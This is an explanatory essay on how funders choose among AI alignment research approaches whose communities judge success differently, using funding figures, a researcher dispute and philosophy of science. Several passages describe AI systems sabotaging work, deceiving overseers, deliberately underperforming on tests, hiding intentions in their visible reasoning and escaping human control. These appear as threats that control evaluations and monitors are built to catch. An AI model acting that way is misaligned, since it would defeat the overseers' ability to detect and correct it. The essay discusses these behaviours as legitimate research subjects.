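# How to choose among alignment research approaches whose communities judge success differently

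## What are the rival bets, and why is there no neutral judge?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the goal as AI that follows human intent without harmful side effects and that people can still oversee and control. Researchers also use narrower definitions, some of which conflict.

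Choosing among approaches is hard largely because the systems people worry about most do not exist yet. Researchers can train, test and take apart today's models, but a method that works on those may fail on a system far more capable than the people checking it. Whether a result counts as progress therefore depends on how closely one expects future systems to resemble present ones, and researchers disagree about that. They have formed camps, each favouring one approach and sharing a standard of success. Philanthropists and governments, who pay for much of the work outside AI companies, have to bet on these approaches before anyone knows which will succeed, and nearly everyone who knows enough to advise them belongs to a camp.

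### Three approaches

The largest group works on training and overseeing current models. An AI company starts with a model that has learned to predict text and adjusts it until it behaves as the company wants, often by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Oversight adds monitors, AI critics and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, estimates that more than 500 people work on the training side "in some sense", though the number is rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. According to the survey, the approach is enough only if, among other things, models find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt and training for wanted behaviour also removes the unwanted kind.

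Success here means a measured change in what a model does. One example is the control evaluation, a test of whether people could safely use a model that was secretly working against them. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to a call for technical AI safety proposals, describes how to run one. Researchers pick tasks that resemble valuable real work but also give a malicious model an opening to do harm. A blue team designs the arrangement of models, monitors and human checks for carrying out the tasks. A red team takes over the models that the blue team cannot trust and tries to achieve a harmful side goal before the blue team shuts it down. The field makes progress if next year's arrangement stops more sabotage while still getting the work done. A year is wasted if its results reveal nothing about real models or fail under the first serious attack. The guide gives an example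 of the second failure. Developers hoped to make models "unlearn" dangerous facts, but three groups of researchers found that existing methods did not remove the information.

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal workings. A language model is an enormous collection of numbers, and its builders can run it without knowing how it arrives at an answer. Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious form, aims to reverse-engineer the computation. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that people need this kind of understanding before models become overwhelmingly powerful. By the field's original standard, success means explaining what the parts do and why they produce the output. A model can pass a behavioural test for the wrong reasons, so a year of work that only raises test scores brings researchers no closer to that explanation.

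But interpretability researchers no longer agree among themselves. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems that seem to stand directly in the way of a good outcome, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can score today and which stand in for what matters later. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founding figures, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he used to see a low chance of an enormous benefit from the work and now sees a high chance of a medium one. The field's biggest bet was sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate features that researchers hope people can name. They disappointed, and much simpler detectors called probes often did better. After that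 experience, a pragmatist will consider a year wasted if it produces a beautiful account of some mechanism that helps with nothing. A researcher who still favors ambitious reverse-engineering fears ending up with many tools that work for now, but models that are as opaque as ever.

Theorists want reasons for confidence that they can state before anyone builds the dangerous system. Resolution, a nonprofit that started in June 2026 under the name Sequent, is the largest group of this kind. Its founders ask why good behaviour in situations that people control should carry over to situations that nobody controls. One answer would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training procedure's chance of producing unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level as training time and data grow. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution's founders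 do not expect to produce one for neural networks. They plan to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, then bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as possible. They would also count it as a success to find an obstacle that shows alignment is hard.

They describe most of the AI companies' methods as "essentially reactive", meaning that the methods work but come with no principled account of when they will stop working. Their rule of thumb is that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". On this view, a year spent patching one failure after another is mostly wasted, even if the results look good.

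The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is an older theory group, and its standard is more concrete than one might expect. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back as its executive director in 2026, gives the example of feeding randomly generated maths problems to GPT-5.6. Anyone can run the model and count how many it solves. Nobody can work out that number by analysing how the network operates, and ARC wants to be able to. The same kind of explanation, Christiano hopes, would predict when a model that tells the truth in training will stop doing so. The plan needs two things to be true. Good explanations of what networks do have to exist, which he thinks very likely, and finding one must not be much harder than finding the behaviour was in the first place, to which he gives less than even odds. Overall he puts about 10% on ARC reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human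 researchers obsolete. If it is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of knowing within six to twelve months. (He was recruiting for ARC when he wrote this.)

Suppose a team spends a year building a monitor that catches nearly every sabotage attempt by today's models. An oversight researcher will call that an excellent result. An interpretability researcher may wonder whether the monitor detects an intention to sabotage or only a superficial habit of the tested models. A theorist will ask why the monitor should keep working on a model clever enough to reason about it. All three can accept every measurement and still disagree about whether a funder should pay for another year of the work.

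### Who chooses, and how

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the dominant philanthropic funder and draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who seek or give money in the field, lists the following as the five largest funders by expected giving in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses from public information, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another's projects.

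| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Staff (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | 8 |

By these numbers, Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the money. Its own *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected for 2026.

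The 2025 call for proposals shows one way such a funder chooses, which is to tell researchers in advance what it wants to fund. The guide described 21 research areas, with a star for the funder's favourites and a dagger for areas where proposals would face a high bar. The funder advised applicants torn between several areas to avoid those with daggers. The first four areas all had stars and concerned how existing language models behave under pressure: inputs that trigger misbehaviour, control evaluations, models with deliberately planted flaws, and new ways to prevent rare but severe failures. Interpretability and theory came further down the list. The eligibility rules within an area were detailed. A study of misbehaviour, for instance, had to involve a model competently pursuing a goal it should not pursue, because the funder expected mere blunders to disappear as models improved. That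 rule is sensible, but it also settles the scientific question of which failures will matter later before reviewers read any proposals.

Much of the money never passes through an open call. Hazell (2026) describes the work in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, after two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team. A grantmaker reads a proposal, investigates it, often reshapes the plan or the budget, and writes a recommendation for senior colleagues. Grantmakers also think up organisations that ought to exist and look for founders. In 2026 Coefficient Giving reduced the number of approvals required, so a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that draws top mathematicians into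 AI safety.

The biggest bet so far is on theory. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on a combination of hiring success and need for computing power. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). A funder can check hiring and computing needs without deciding whether Resolution's theorems are any good, whereas a condition about research progress would have required someone to make that judgement.

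Coefficient Giving's staff have supported the oversight approach as well as the theory camp. Besides this grant, they recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, the group best known for AI control, which is part of the oversight approach.

The UK's Alignment Project works more like a research council. It opened in July 2025 and drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute screened every one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and kept 101. Those applicants refined their plans with the institute's staff, then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding. Most of the choosing therefore happened at the screening stage, on criteria such as relevance and actionability that a theorist and an engineer would apply differently. The winners are still varied, and include economists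 who study the design of rules and incentives, and physicists working on a training method with more predictable results.

The project has £27 million in total funding, some of it from AI companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that the dominant methods may not scale, in which case the world will need outside work that does not share their weaknesses.

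### The argument over interpretability

In May 2026 these disagreements came out in an unusually frank exchange. Dan Braun, who works on interpretability, had posted a note on *Dan Braun's Shortform*, his page of brief posts, thanking people who took risks on ambitious safety research that did not pay off. He added that jobs and funding in the field are biased against ambition.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that it would help to know which ambitious work Braun was glad about. His own short list included ARC's work, judged by what people could have known at the time. He thought mechanistic interpretability had been "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall", because the people who went into it could have been doing something else. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse, and wished its practitioners had either become pragmatic earlier or described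 their progress much more carefully. He accepted Braun's point about jobs but mostly did not accept the one about funding.

Braun answered that they probably differed over how much more valuable ambitious work is than incremental work. He counted some mechanistic interpretability as a good bet, along with deep learning theory and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what it is to be an agent). But he called it incremental to apply sparse autoencoders to one more problem or improve them slightly. Another participant complained that people use "ambitious interp" for work that isn't ambitious at all.

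Some of Shlegeris's case has support inside interpretability. Nanda told Wiblin in an interview that the field is probably too popular relative to other alignment research, though he thought it still needs people. I would not conclude that ARC and interpretability are cleanly separate, with one a good bet and the other a bad one.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the most ambitious interpretability work as quite similar to ARC's agenda. He thinks people should analyse the two in the same way, although he expects ARC's version to do better. Shlegeris's two verdicts are consistent, because a complaint about how many people interpretability absorbed need not apply to a small group doing something similar. But a funder who asked both men about "interpretability" would get answers based on different definitions of the term.

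A Coefficient Giving grantmaker added that over the previous year the funder had granted around $40 million to people using mathematical methods to get stronger assurance of safety, counting only researchers who already knew the alignment literature well. The grantmaker did not claim that this was enough. About two months later, Resolution alone received four times that amount.

### What a neutral judge would need

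A neutral judge would be able to follow the work, have no stake in who gets the funding, and not start from one camp's idea of success. Many people meet only one or two of these conditions.

Shlegeris is clearly qualified to criticise interpretability research. He led Redwood's work on it in 2022, according to Clearer Thinking (2022), a podcast that interviewed him that year. But his organisation competes with interpretability groups for researchers and for Coefficient Giving's money. Braun has the same conflict of interest on the interpretability side. This doesn't make either of them wrong, but a funder cannot treat either opinion as neutral.

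Few people are competent to judge this research. One participant in the exchange guessed, with 80% confidence, that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate the more ambitious proposals, and that they tend to have strong opinions and research of their own that they would rather be doing. That commenter had never sat in on a funding decision about work outside the mainstream. Braun partly disagreed, saying that funders ask leading interpretability researchers about proposals far less often than those researchers could handle. If he is right, funders could reduce the shortage by asking more often, but they would also bring in more people with something to gain.

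Professional grantmakers do not apply for the grants, so they look like the natural alternative, but there are very few of them. Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders, advisers and people in adjacent roles. He called the estimate low-confidence and said it took him 20 minutes. The *Bulletin* gives Coefficient Giving alone 70 staff, presumably because it counts everyone who works on AI safety there. Even so, Hazell's range implies roughly $17 million to $33 million or more per person in 2026, given a total of over $1 billion to direct. He saw plausibly good enough proposals rejected or left in a queue because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. The job also rewards breadth. Grantmakers know one or two areas well and have to defer on much of the rest, and most of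 the people who know enough to advise them are researchers in the camps.

In a field this small, it is hard to find judges with no stake in the outcome. Resolution's founding team includes Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK institute, and others from the team there that ran the Alignment Project. They used to choose among alignment proposals, then received the largest technical safety grant in the field, and will choose again because the grant includes a small budget for regranting. There is nothing improper in this, since the people who know enough to pick good theory projects are often the people one would want to do them. Newer arrangements can give judges a different kind of stake. Lightcone Commons, a platform that uses a version of the S-process (a method for combining several evaluators' preferences), lets funders decide whose ranking to follow. One evaluator reports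 in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the pay is 2% of the money a funder directs through that evaluator's ranking. An outsider with no project to protect could do this job, but would earn more by ranking projects in a way that funders like.

Independence from a camp's standard is probably the rarest of the three, since people become competent by working in a camp and learn its standard as they train. That standard can shape decisions without any favouritism. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* sets out a policy of looking for technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. The policy is honest and openly stated, but it puts a proposal to build a very good monitor for today's models at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the proposal's quality.

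Judges could come from outside the alignment camps. A mathematician or an economist may have no stake in any camp and enough technical skill to check an argument, but may not be able to tell an important alignment problem from a merely elegant one. A participant in the May exchange doubted that good research taste in other fields carries over. The nearest outsiders, AI ethics researchers who study bias and other present harms, have their own standards and little contact with the alignment camps. In a 2025 study of the research literature, Roytburg and Miller found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers keep largely to their own groups. The study covers publications and does not show how either group would score a grant, but it suggests that few people have ties to both.

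Written rules might make up for the shortage of neutral people. The head of an AI governance advocacy group complained in 2025 that the major AI safety funders apply no formal criteria to most governance grants, so that neither applicants nor funders can tell whether decisions follow from stated goals. Several of those funders had rejected the group, so the complaint calls for some caution, but the rejection letters did contain no scores or benchmarks. In the funders' defence, Open Philanthropy published a list of considerations for governance grants, including track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, and told applicants that it weighed them holistically. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, had its managers score each application from −5 to +5 and set a threshold for the average. It also deliberately employed managers with different principles. Another grantmaker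 worried that applicants would chase explicit targets.

The complaint was about policy advocacy, and it applies only partly to alignment research. Its model was public funding for homelessness services in the United States, where a programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged. Written criteria work well there because nobody disputes that an apartment counts. A funder of alignment research could write down its reasons, which would help applicants. But before it could award points for progress, it would have to decide how many to give a proof compared with a fall in the rate of sabotage, and the people it would ask disagree about that.

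## In what sense can the bets not be compared?

Two things are incommensurable if they have no common measure. Greek mathematicians discovered that no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. They could still see that the diagonal was longer. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, makes the same point about choices: one option can be better than another even if no unit measures both. So even if two alignment bets are incommensurable, a funder's choice between them need not be arbitrary.

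In disputes about research, people also use the word for several disagreements that have little to do with units. Evidence could settle some of them.

### Four disagreements under one word

Suppose two advisers read a proposal to build a monitor that detects sabotage by AI models. One wants to fund it and the other doesn't.

Perhaps they only assign different probabilities to the same facts. Both think the monitor is worth the money if it still works on models two years from now, but one puts the chance at 70% and the other at 20%. Evidence can resolve this disagreement, sometimes quickly, as Christiano thinks it may for ARC's programme.

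Or their threat models differ, meaning their views of where the harm will come from. An adviser who fears a capable model that deliberately undermines people will want the monitor. Someone who mostly fears unreliable software in hospitals and police departments will see little use for it, even if it works perfectly. The dispute about AI takeover is largely, but not wholly, about facts. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, argue that it is factual because almost nobody wants a takeover, so researchers who give it low priority must find it implausible. But someone can find takeover plausible and still believe that nobody can do much about it yet, or care more about people whom AI harms now. Evidence could in principle settle the factual part of the dispute, but the most convincing evidence of a takeover risk might arrive too late to use.

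The advisers may also have different standards of evidence. One is satisfied when the monitor survives a hundred staged attacks, while the other wants an argument for why those results should carry over to a cleverer model, which another hundred attacks will not provide. Evidence can help only indirectly, through a track record of whether earlier monitors that survived staged attacks kept working on the next generation of models. Jha and colleagues add that careful measurement and speculation differ only in degree. Even using a benchmark score to judge a model's abilities requires assuming that the benchmark measures them.

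Finally, the advisers may agree on every number and still want different things. One prefers a near-certain reduction in present harm, and the other a small chance of preventing human extinction. No experiment will change these preferences, though the same proposal might turn out to be best by both.

Real arguments mix differences in values with differences in forecasts. When Braun and Shlegeris disagreed over how much more valuable ambitious research is than incremental research, they were probably making different forecasts about what ambitious research would produce, though it sounded like a difference in values.

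### Do the camps have rival paradigms?

The idea that scientists can lack a shared standard comes mainly from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). What Kuhn calls a paradigm is roughly the set of concepts, methods and model achievements that a scientific community shares. It determines which problems a good theory has to solve. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his mechanics because it did not explain how bodies attract one another, an explanation that followers of Aristotle and Descartes required of any mechanics. Once physicists accepted Newton's mechanics, they stopped treating the question as scientific, and they returned to it only with general relativity.

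According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn later wrote that scientists share values such as accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but weigh and apply them differently. There is "no neutral algorithm for theory choice", so two reasonable people can look at the same record and back different theories. Kuhn repeatedly denied that this made theories incomparable or science irrational.

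That describes the alignment camps rather well. An oversight researcher and a theorist both value accuracy and scope, but the oversight researcher gives more weight to measuring existing models accurately, while the theorist gives more weight to whether a result covers models that don't exist.

The camps need not each have a paradigm. Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has not yet settled on shared foundations. This seems right for the field as a whole, since no single achievement serves all the camps as a model of good work. Individual camps are closer to having one. The control evaluation, with its red and blue teams, is a template that other groups can repeat against stronger attacks, much like what Kuhn called normal science. In his late work, Kuhn compared the branching of disciplines to the formation of species, and thought that neighbouring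 specialities could become incommensurable because their members learn to classify the same things differently. This describes the alignment camps better than his picture of an old theory giving way to a new one.

Even so, it exaggerates how badly the camps understand each other. Kuhn thought a scientist could become bilingual, and alignment has people like that. Shlegeris led interpretability research before he became one of its critics, so his criticism is unlikely to come from misunderstanding it. The camps mostly disagree about how to weigh evidence, which is a smaller problem than lacking a common language. A funder should be careful with the label "pre-paradigmatic", because it can become an excuse for never producing results.

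### Lakatos's test has no deadline

Imre Lakatos wanted a standard that would apply across rival programmes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, he came to judge research programmes rather than single theories. A programme is a series of theories with the same hard core of central claims. When a prediction fails, its members keep the core and change the auxiliary assumptions around it. Lakatos accepted this as long as the programme remained progressive, meaning that each new version predicts facts that neither its rivals nor conventional wisdom would lead anyone to expect, and some of those predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to correctly predict when and where a comet would return. A programme degenerates if it predicts nothing new, or if its new predictions keep failing and its members explain the failures away afterwards.

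A funder could use this test now. The oversight camp would gain little credit if a monitor caught the kind of sabotage everyone expected it to catch. But if ARC correctly predicted when a truthful model would start to lie, it would deserve a lot of credit, because no other camp can predict that.

Lakatos also had a version of the test for theoretical work, much of which predicts no observations. He applied it to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. Carnap's attempts raised smaller problems, and solving some of those raised smaller ones still, until the programme was producing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos called this a degenerating problem-shift, in which researchers end up solving less interesting problems than the one they began with, and in the extreme case only problems of their own making.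 A reviewer could check each year whether the gap between Resolution's simplifying assumptions and actual practice has narrowed, or whether its newest theorems only repair the previous ones. But Lakatos allowed a programme to change its problem if the new one was more important, and camps will disagree about importance.

A worse difficulty is that Lakatos admitted a degenerating programme can recover. His friend Paul Feyerabend turned this admission against him in an essay published alongside Lakatos's main paper on the method in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). If recovery is always possible, nobody can use the test to decide when to give up without setting a time limit, and any limit would be arbitrary. Feyerabend thought that scientists had at some point broken every proposed rule of method and made progress by doing so.

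Two historical cases give him some support. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift over the year. Astronomers could not detect this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus, and they were right not to wait for it. The second case is more embarrassing because it came from Lakatos's own circle. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, judged that the programme explaining differences between groups' IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn reported large IQ gains between generations of the same populations. Heredity could not explain these gains, and the environmental programme took the lead.

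Feyerabend's objection is stronger against a scientist who wants to know whether a programme is finished than against a funder who has to spend this year's money. A funder can treat degeneration as evidence that the programme will probably disappoint next year, cut the grant, and restore it if the programme recovers. But people leave in the meantime, and the programme cannot recover if no staff remain.

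### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Philosophers of value ask whether two options could be impossible to rank even if everyone agreed on the evidence. In Joseph Raz's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells, a person chooses between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and they do not seem equal either.

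The argument for this applies to grants as well as careers. Let A be a grant for a year of theory, and B a grant of the same size for a year of work on monitors.

1. After careful thought, the funder finds that neither A nor B is better.
2. The theory group discovers that it can have an extra fortnight of a mathematician's time for free. This improved grant, A+, is better than A.
3. The funder still does not find A+ better than B. A fortnight is too little to decide between such different projects.
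4. If A and B were exactly equal, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equal.

Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. A funder can use it to check quickly whether two proposals described as "about the same" are truly tied. If they were, the smallest advantage would make one of them better, so if it takes much more than that, they were not tied.

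Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems to have been the more creative, she argues, but they were not equally creative either. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. One small step up the series should not make comparison impossible, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo.

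Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough of them does. If "comparable with" is vague, small steps of this kind prove nothing.

The rival reading explains the whole problem as vagueness. Some people are borderline bald, and counting their hairs would not settle whether they are bald. John Broome and others think "better than" has borderline cases of the same sort. On this view it is neither true nor false that A is better than B, and we don't need a fourth relation. Espinoza contends in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that we cannot use that argument to distinguish vagueness from a fourth relation. Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, but several philosophers have found counterexamples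 to a principle about comparisons that he relied on. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, also doubts Broome's conclusion and builds a formal model in which both can occur.

Funders do not need the philosophical debate to be settled, because most of their hard cases fit a simpler explanation, which is that one bet may be better but nobody knows which. Funders can test this by imagining that they knew everything relevant, including how future models will work, which methods will survive and what each grant will lead to. If the ranking would then be obvious, the problem was ignorance. For example, someone who knew that a theory grant would produce nothing useful would rarely consider it on a par with a monitoring grant. By contrast, Derek Parfit, who defended a relation similar to parity, said that his kind of imprecision would be "part of what we would know if we knew the full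 facts".

Parity is more plausible where values differ. On Rabinowicz's account of parity, two options are on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either. Two grantmakers could then rank two proposals in opposite orders without either being mistaken, and even long discussion need not lead them to agree.

### When one camp's progress is another's setback

The camps in this dispute mostly worry about the same event, losing control of very capable AI, but many other people also call their work alignment. Jha and colleagues sort the uses of the word into three ideals and argue that progress towards one can move us further from another.

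Under the ideal of task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its developers want. Under social judiciousness, a system in use, considered together with all its surroundings, is misaligned if it creates or worsens harmful trends in society. Takeover avoidance is about the goals of future systems that could escape human control.

Their main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. Someone who cares about social judiciousness will want to reduce it so that models spread less misinformation. Someone who worries about takeover may object that a model with a better grasp of facts is more competent, and may also know more about its own situation, including when people are testing it. If its goals are bad, this would help it deceive its overseers or deliberately underperform on a test. Unless the intervention comes with specific safeguards,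 the two groups will disagree about whether it is progress or a danger.

The argument is weakest where it moves from fewer hallucinations to better deception. A model could hallucinate less by learning to decline questions when it is unsure, and it is far from obvious that this would help it scheme. Jha and colleagues accept that the size of the effect is an empirical question, and they propose measuring how often attempts to reduce hallucination also increase the abilities that deception needs. Their other example seems stronger to me. Developers can train a model so that its visible reasoning never looks objectionable. Users may like this, but it can teach the model to hide what it intends.

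One could object that such conflicts are rare and most work serves all three ideals. Jha and colleagues partly agree, since filtering harmful material out of training data may help with both social harms and takeover while making models only slightly less useful, and outside testing of models may be valuable on every view. But they reply that testing covers many different things, so a regulator worried about demographic bias could end up paying for tests of whether a model can copy itself. They also say that anyone who claims the ideals are broadly compatible should argue for it.

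This reply is weaker than the original example, because a test of the wrong thing wastes money but does not make the other problem worse. And a few conflicts don't show how common conflicts are, so both sides bear the burden of proof. Even if the three ideals never conflicted, a funder would still have to choose, because ten projects that each serve all three can compete for the same million dollars.

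It helps to ask each camp whether a proposal is less valuable than the alternatives and, separately, whether it is harmful. Funding a project that a camp considers only less valuable costs no more than the grant, but if the camp is right that a project is harmful, some of the money spent elsewhere also goes to undoing the damage.

### Is it all just probability?

One could object that the bets do have a common measure. Each one lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by some amount, and the best bet is the one that lowers it most for the money. On this view, threat models are probabilities of different disasters, and standards of evidence are beliefs about how well a proof or an experiment predicts what will happen, so the communities disagree only about probabilities.

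In an invented example, a theory project has a 10% chance of success, and success would lower the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. Its expected benefit is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points. A monitoring project has an 80% chance of success, and success would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 point, but only if future models resemble present ones. An adviser who puts the chance of that resemblance at 50% calculates a benefit of 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4 points and prefers theory. An adviser who puts it at 80% calculates 0.64 points and prefers monitoring. Both advisers judge the projects by the same standard and disagree only about how likely future models are to resemble present ones.

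For camps that all want to prevent a takeover, this view is largely right. It also fits Chang's claim that every comparison needs a "covering consideration", the respect in which things are compared. Two careers may be easy to compare in terms of income even if they are incomparable in terms of happiness. If everyone accepts avoiding catastrophe as the covering consideration, the bets are comparable in principle.

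But choosing that consideration is a value judgment. Researchers who study present harms would not accept that it is all that matters. Even people who do accept it may mean different things by catastrophe, such as extinction, a permanent dictatorship or a slow loss of human influence. One project could make extinction less likely and a permanent dictatorship more likely. Judging its overall effect requires deciding how much weight to give each outcome, and those weights can't be derived from forecasts.

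The other limit is practical. People who disagree only about probabilities usually converge as evidence comes in, but they do so much more slowly if they disagree about what the evidence shows. A theorist and an engineer could watch the same monitor succeed for three years and end up nearly as far apart as they started. If each can offer only a wide range, say a benefit of 0.1 to 2 points, making one proposal slightly cheaper will not settle the choice either. The funder then faces the same pattern as in the small-improvement argument, although here the cause is ignorance.

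### What a funder can decide anyway

Many choices do not need a full ranking. If every camp ranks one bet below another that costs the same, the funder can reject the lower-ranked bet without deciding which camp is right. Checking the camps' reasons first is worthwhile, because they sometimes agree for reasons that contradict each other, which makes their agreement less meaningful than it appears.

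The rule also works when some camps are indifferent, but only in a strict form. If one camp thinks a bet is better and all the others think it at least as good, it wins. It is tempting to relax "at least as good" to "not worse", so that a camp with no opinion cannot block a decision. Hedden shows that the relaxed rule goes round in circles once options can be on a par. Three camps and three bets are enough:

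| Camp | Ranks | Cannot place |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | bet 1 above bet 2 | bet 3 |
| Interpretability | bet 2 above bet 3 | bet 1 |
| Theory | bet 3 above bet 1 | bet 2 |

Bet 1 beats bet 2 because one camp prefers it and no camp thinks it is worse. For the same reason, bet 2 beats bet 3, and bet 3 beats bet 1. Because this produces a cycle, a funder should not record a reviewer's "I can't compare these" as a tie.

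A large enough difference can also decide between unlike bets. Chang points out that two careers may be on a par, but that a big enough rise in salary can make one of them better. A funder who cannot choose between a theory grant and a monitoring grant at the same price can ask how much cheaper one would have to be to make the choice easy. If the answer is half the price, and that grant costs only a third as much as the other, the funder can choose it. Likewise, an excellent monitoring proposal can be better than a careless theory proposal, even if the best work of each kind is hard to rank. Two proposals from the same camp usually already share a standard for comparison.

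Several bets will survive all this. The economist Amartya Sen's answer is that a choice is justified if no available option is better, so the funder may pick any survivor. Risk complicates this rule. Suppose a theory result and a monitoring result are on a par, and AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast. If progress is slow, Grant X will produce a slightly improved theory result and Grant Y will produce the ordinary monitoring result. If progress is fast, X will produce a slightly improved monitoring result and Y will produce the ordinary theory result. X looks better because it offers the same chances of improved versions of the same two results. Yet X's result is not better than Y's in either case, because slightly improving one of two results that are on a par does not make it better than the other. The philosopher Caspar Hare thinks one should take X, and others disagree.

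A funder free to pick any surviving option can also end up worse off over time through switches that each look justified. It could leave a theory programme for a monitoring programme that is no worse, then leave that for a second theory programme that is no worse than the monitoring programme but clearly worse than the first. Broome's remedy is to treat the first choice as a ranking, so a funder that chose monitoring over the first theory programme has also chosen it over any worse one. Research funders also have another reason not to switch, since a team that loses its money after two years may have produced nothing that anyone else can use.

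## When does spreading money beat backing one approach?

Two conditions favour splitting a budget among several defensible approaches over backing one. The first is that each approach has diminishing returns, so the second half of the budget would buy less progress than the first half if both went to the same approach. The second is that the approaches tend to succeed in different circumstances, because a second solution adds little if it works only where the first already does.

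Suppose there are two approaches, A and B, and success with either would be enough. Spending all the money on A gives a 40% chance of success. Splitting it equally gives A a 30% chance and B a 20% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 50% minus the chance that both do.

| How the successes relate | Both succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| B succeeds only where A does | 20% | 30% |
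| Break-even with backing A alone | 10% | 40% |
| Independent | 6% | 44% |
| Never together | 0% | 50% |

Taking half the money away from A lowers its chance of success by 10 percentage points. A then fails in 70 cases out of 100, and B makes up for the loss only if it works in at least 10 of those 70, or one in seven. So a funder learns more by asking B's supporters how likely B is to work if A has failed than how likely it is to work overall.

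Diminishing returns matter just as much. If half the money on A gave only 20%, exactly half of what the whole budget gives, splitting could never beat 40%, even if A and B never succeeded together. (These percentages are invented. Real ones have to come from someone's judgement, and deciding whose is a problem of its own.)

### Dividing researchers between methods

Philosophers of science have studied the same choice for allocating researchers instead of money. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives any one chemist the better chance, so every chemist chooses it, and in Kitcher's story they still haven't found the structure.

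Kitcher gave each method a return function, which is its chance of success with n people working on it. In the simplest version this is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the best chance the method can ever offer and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. If the two methods never both succeed, the best number to put on the likelier one, out of N researchers, is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

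Suppose 100 researchers can work on two methods, one with at most a 60% chance of success and the other with at most 20%. If k is 0.1, the first ten people on a method achieve nearly two-thirds of its maximum chance. The formula then assigns only about 55 people to the first method, even though its maximum chance is three times as high. With this split, the community's chance of success is almost 80%, compared with 60% if everyone works on the first method.

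Much of that gain comes from assuming that the methods never both succeed, which is the best case for splitting. Kitcher made this assumption to simplify the algebra and thought that similar conclusions would hold without it, but they do not hold for every degree of overlap. If the less likely method worked only when the other did, the same split would give slightly under 60%.

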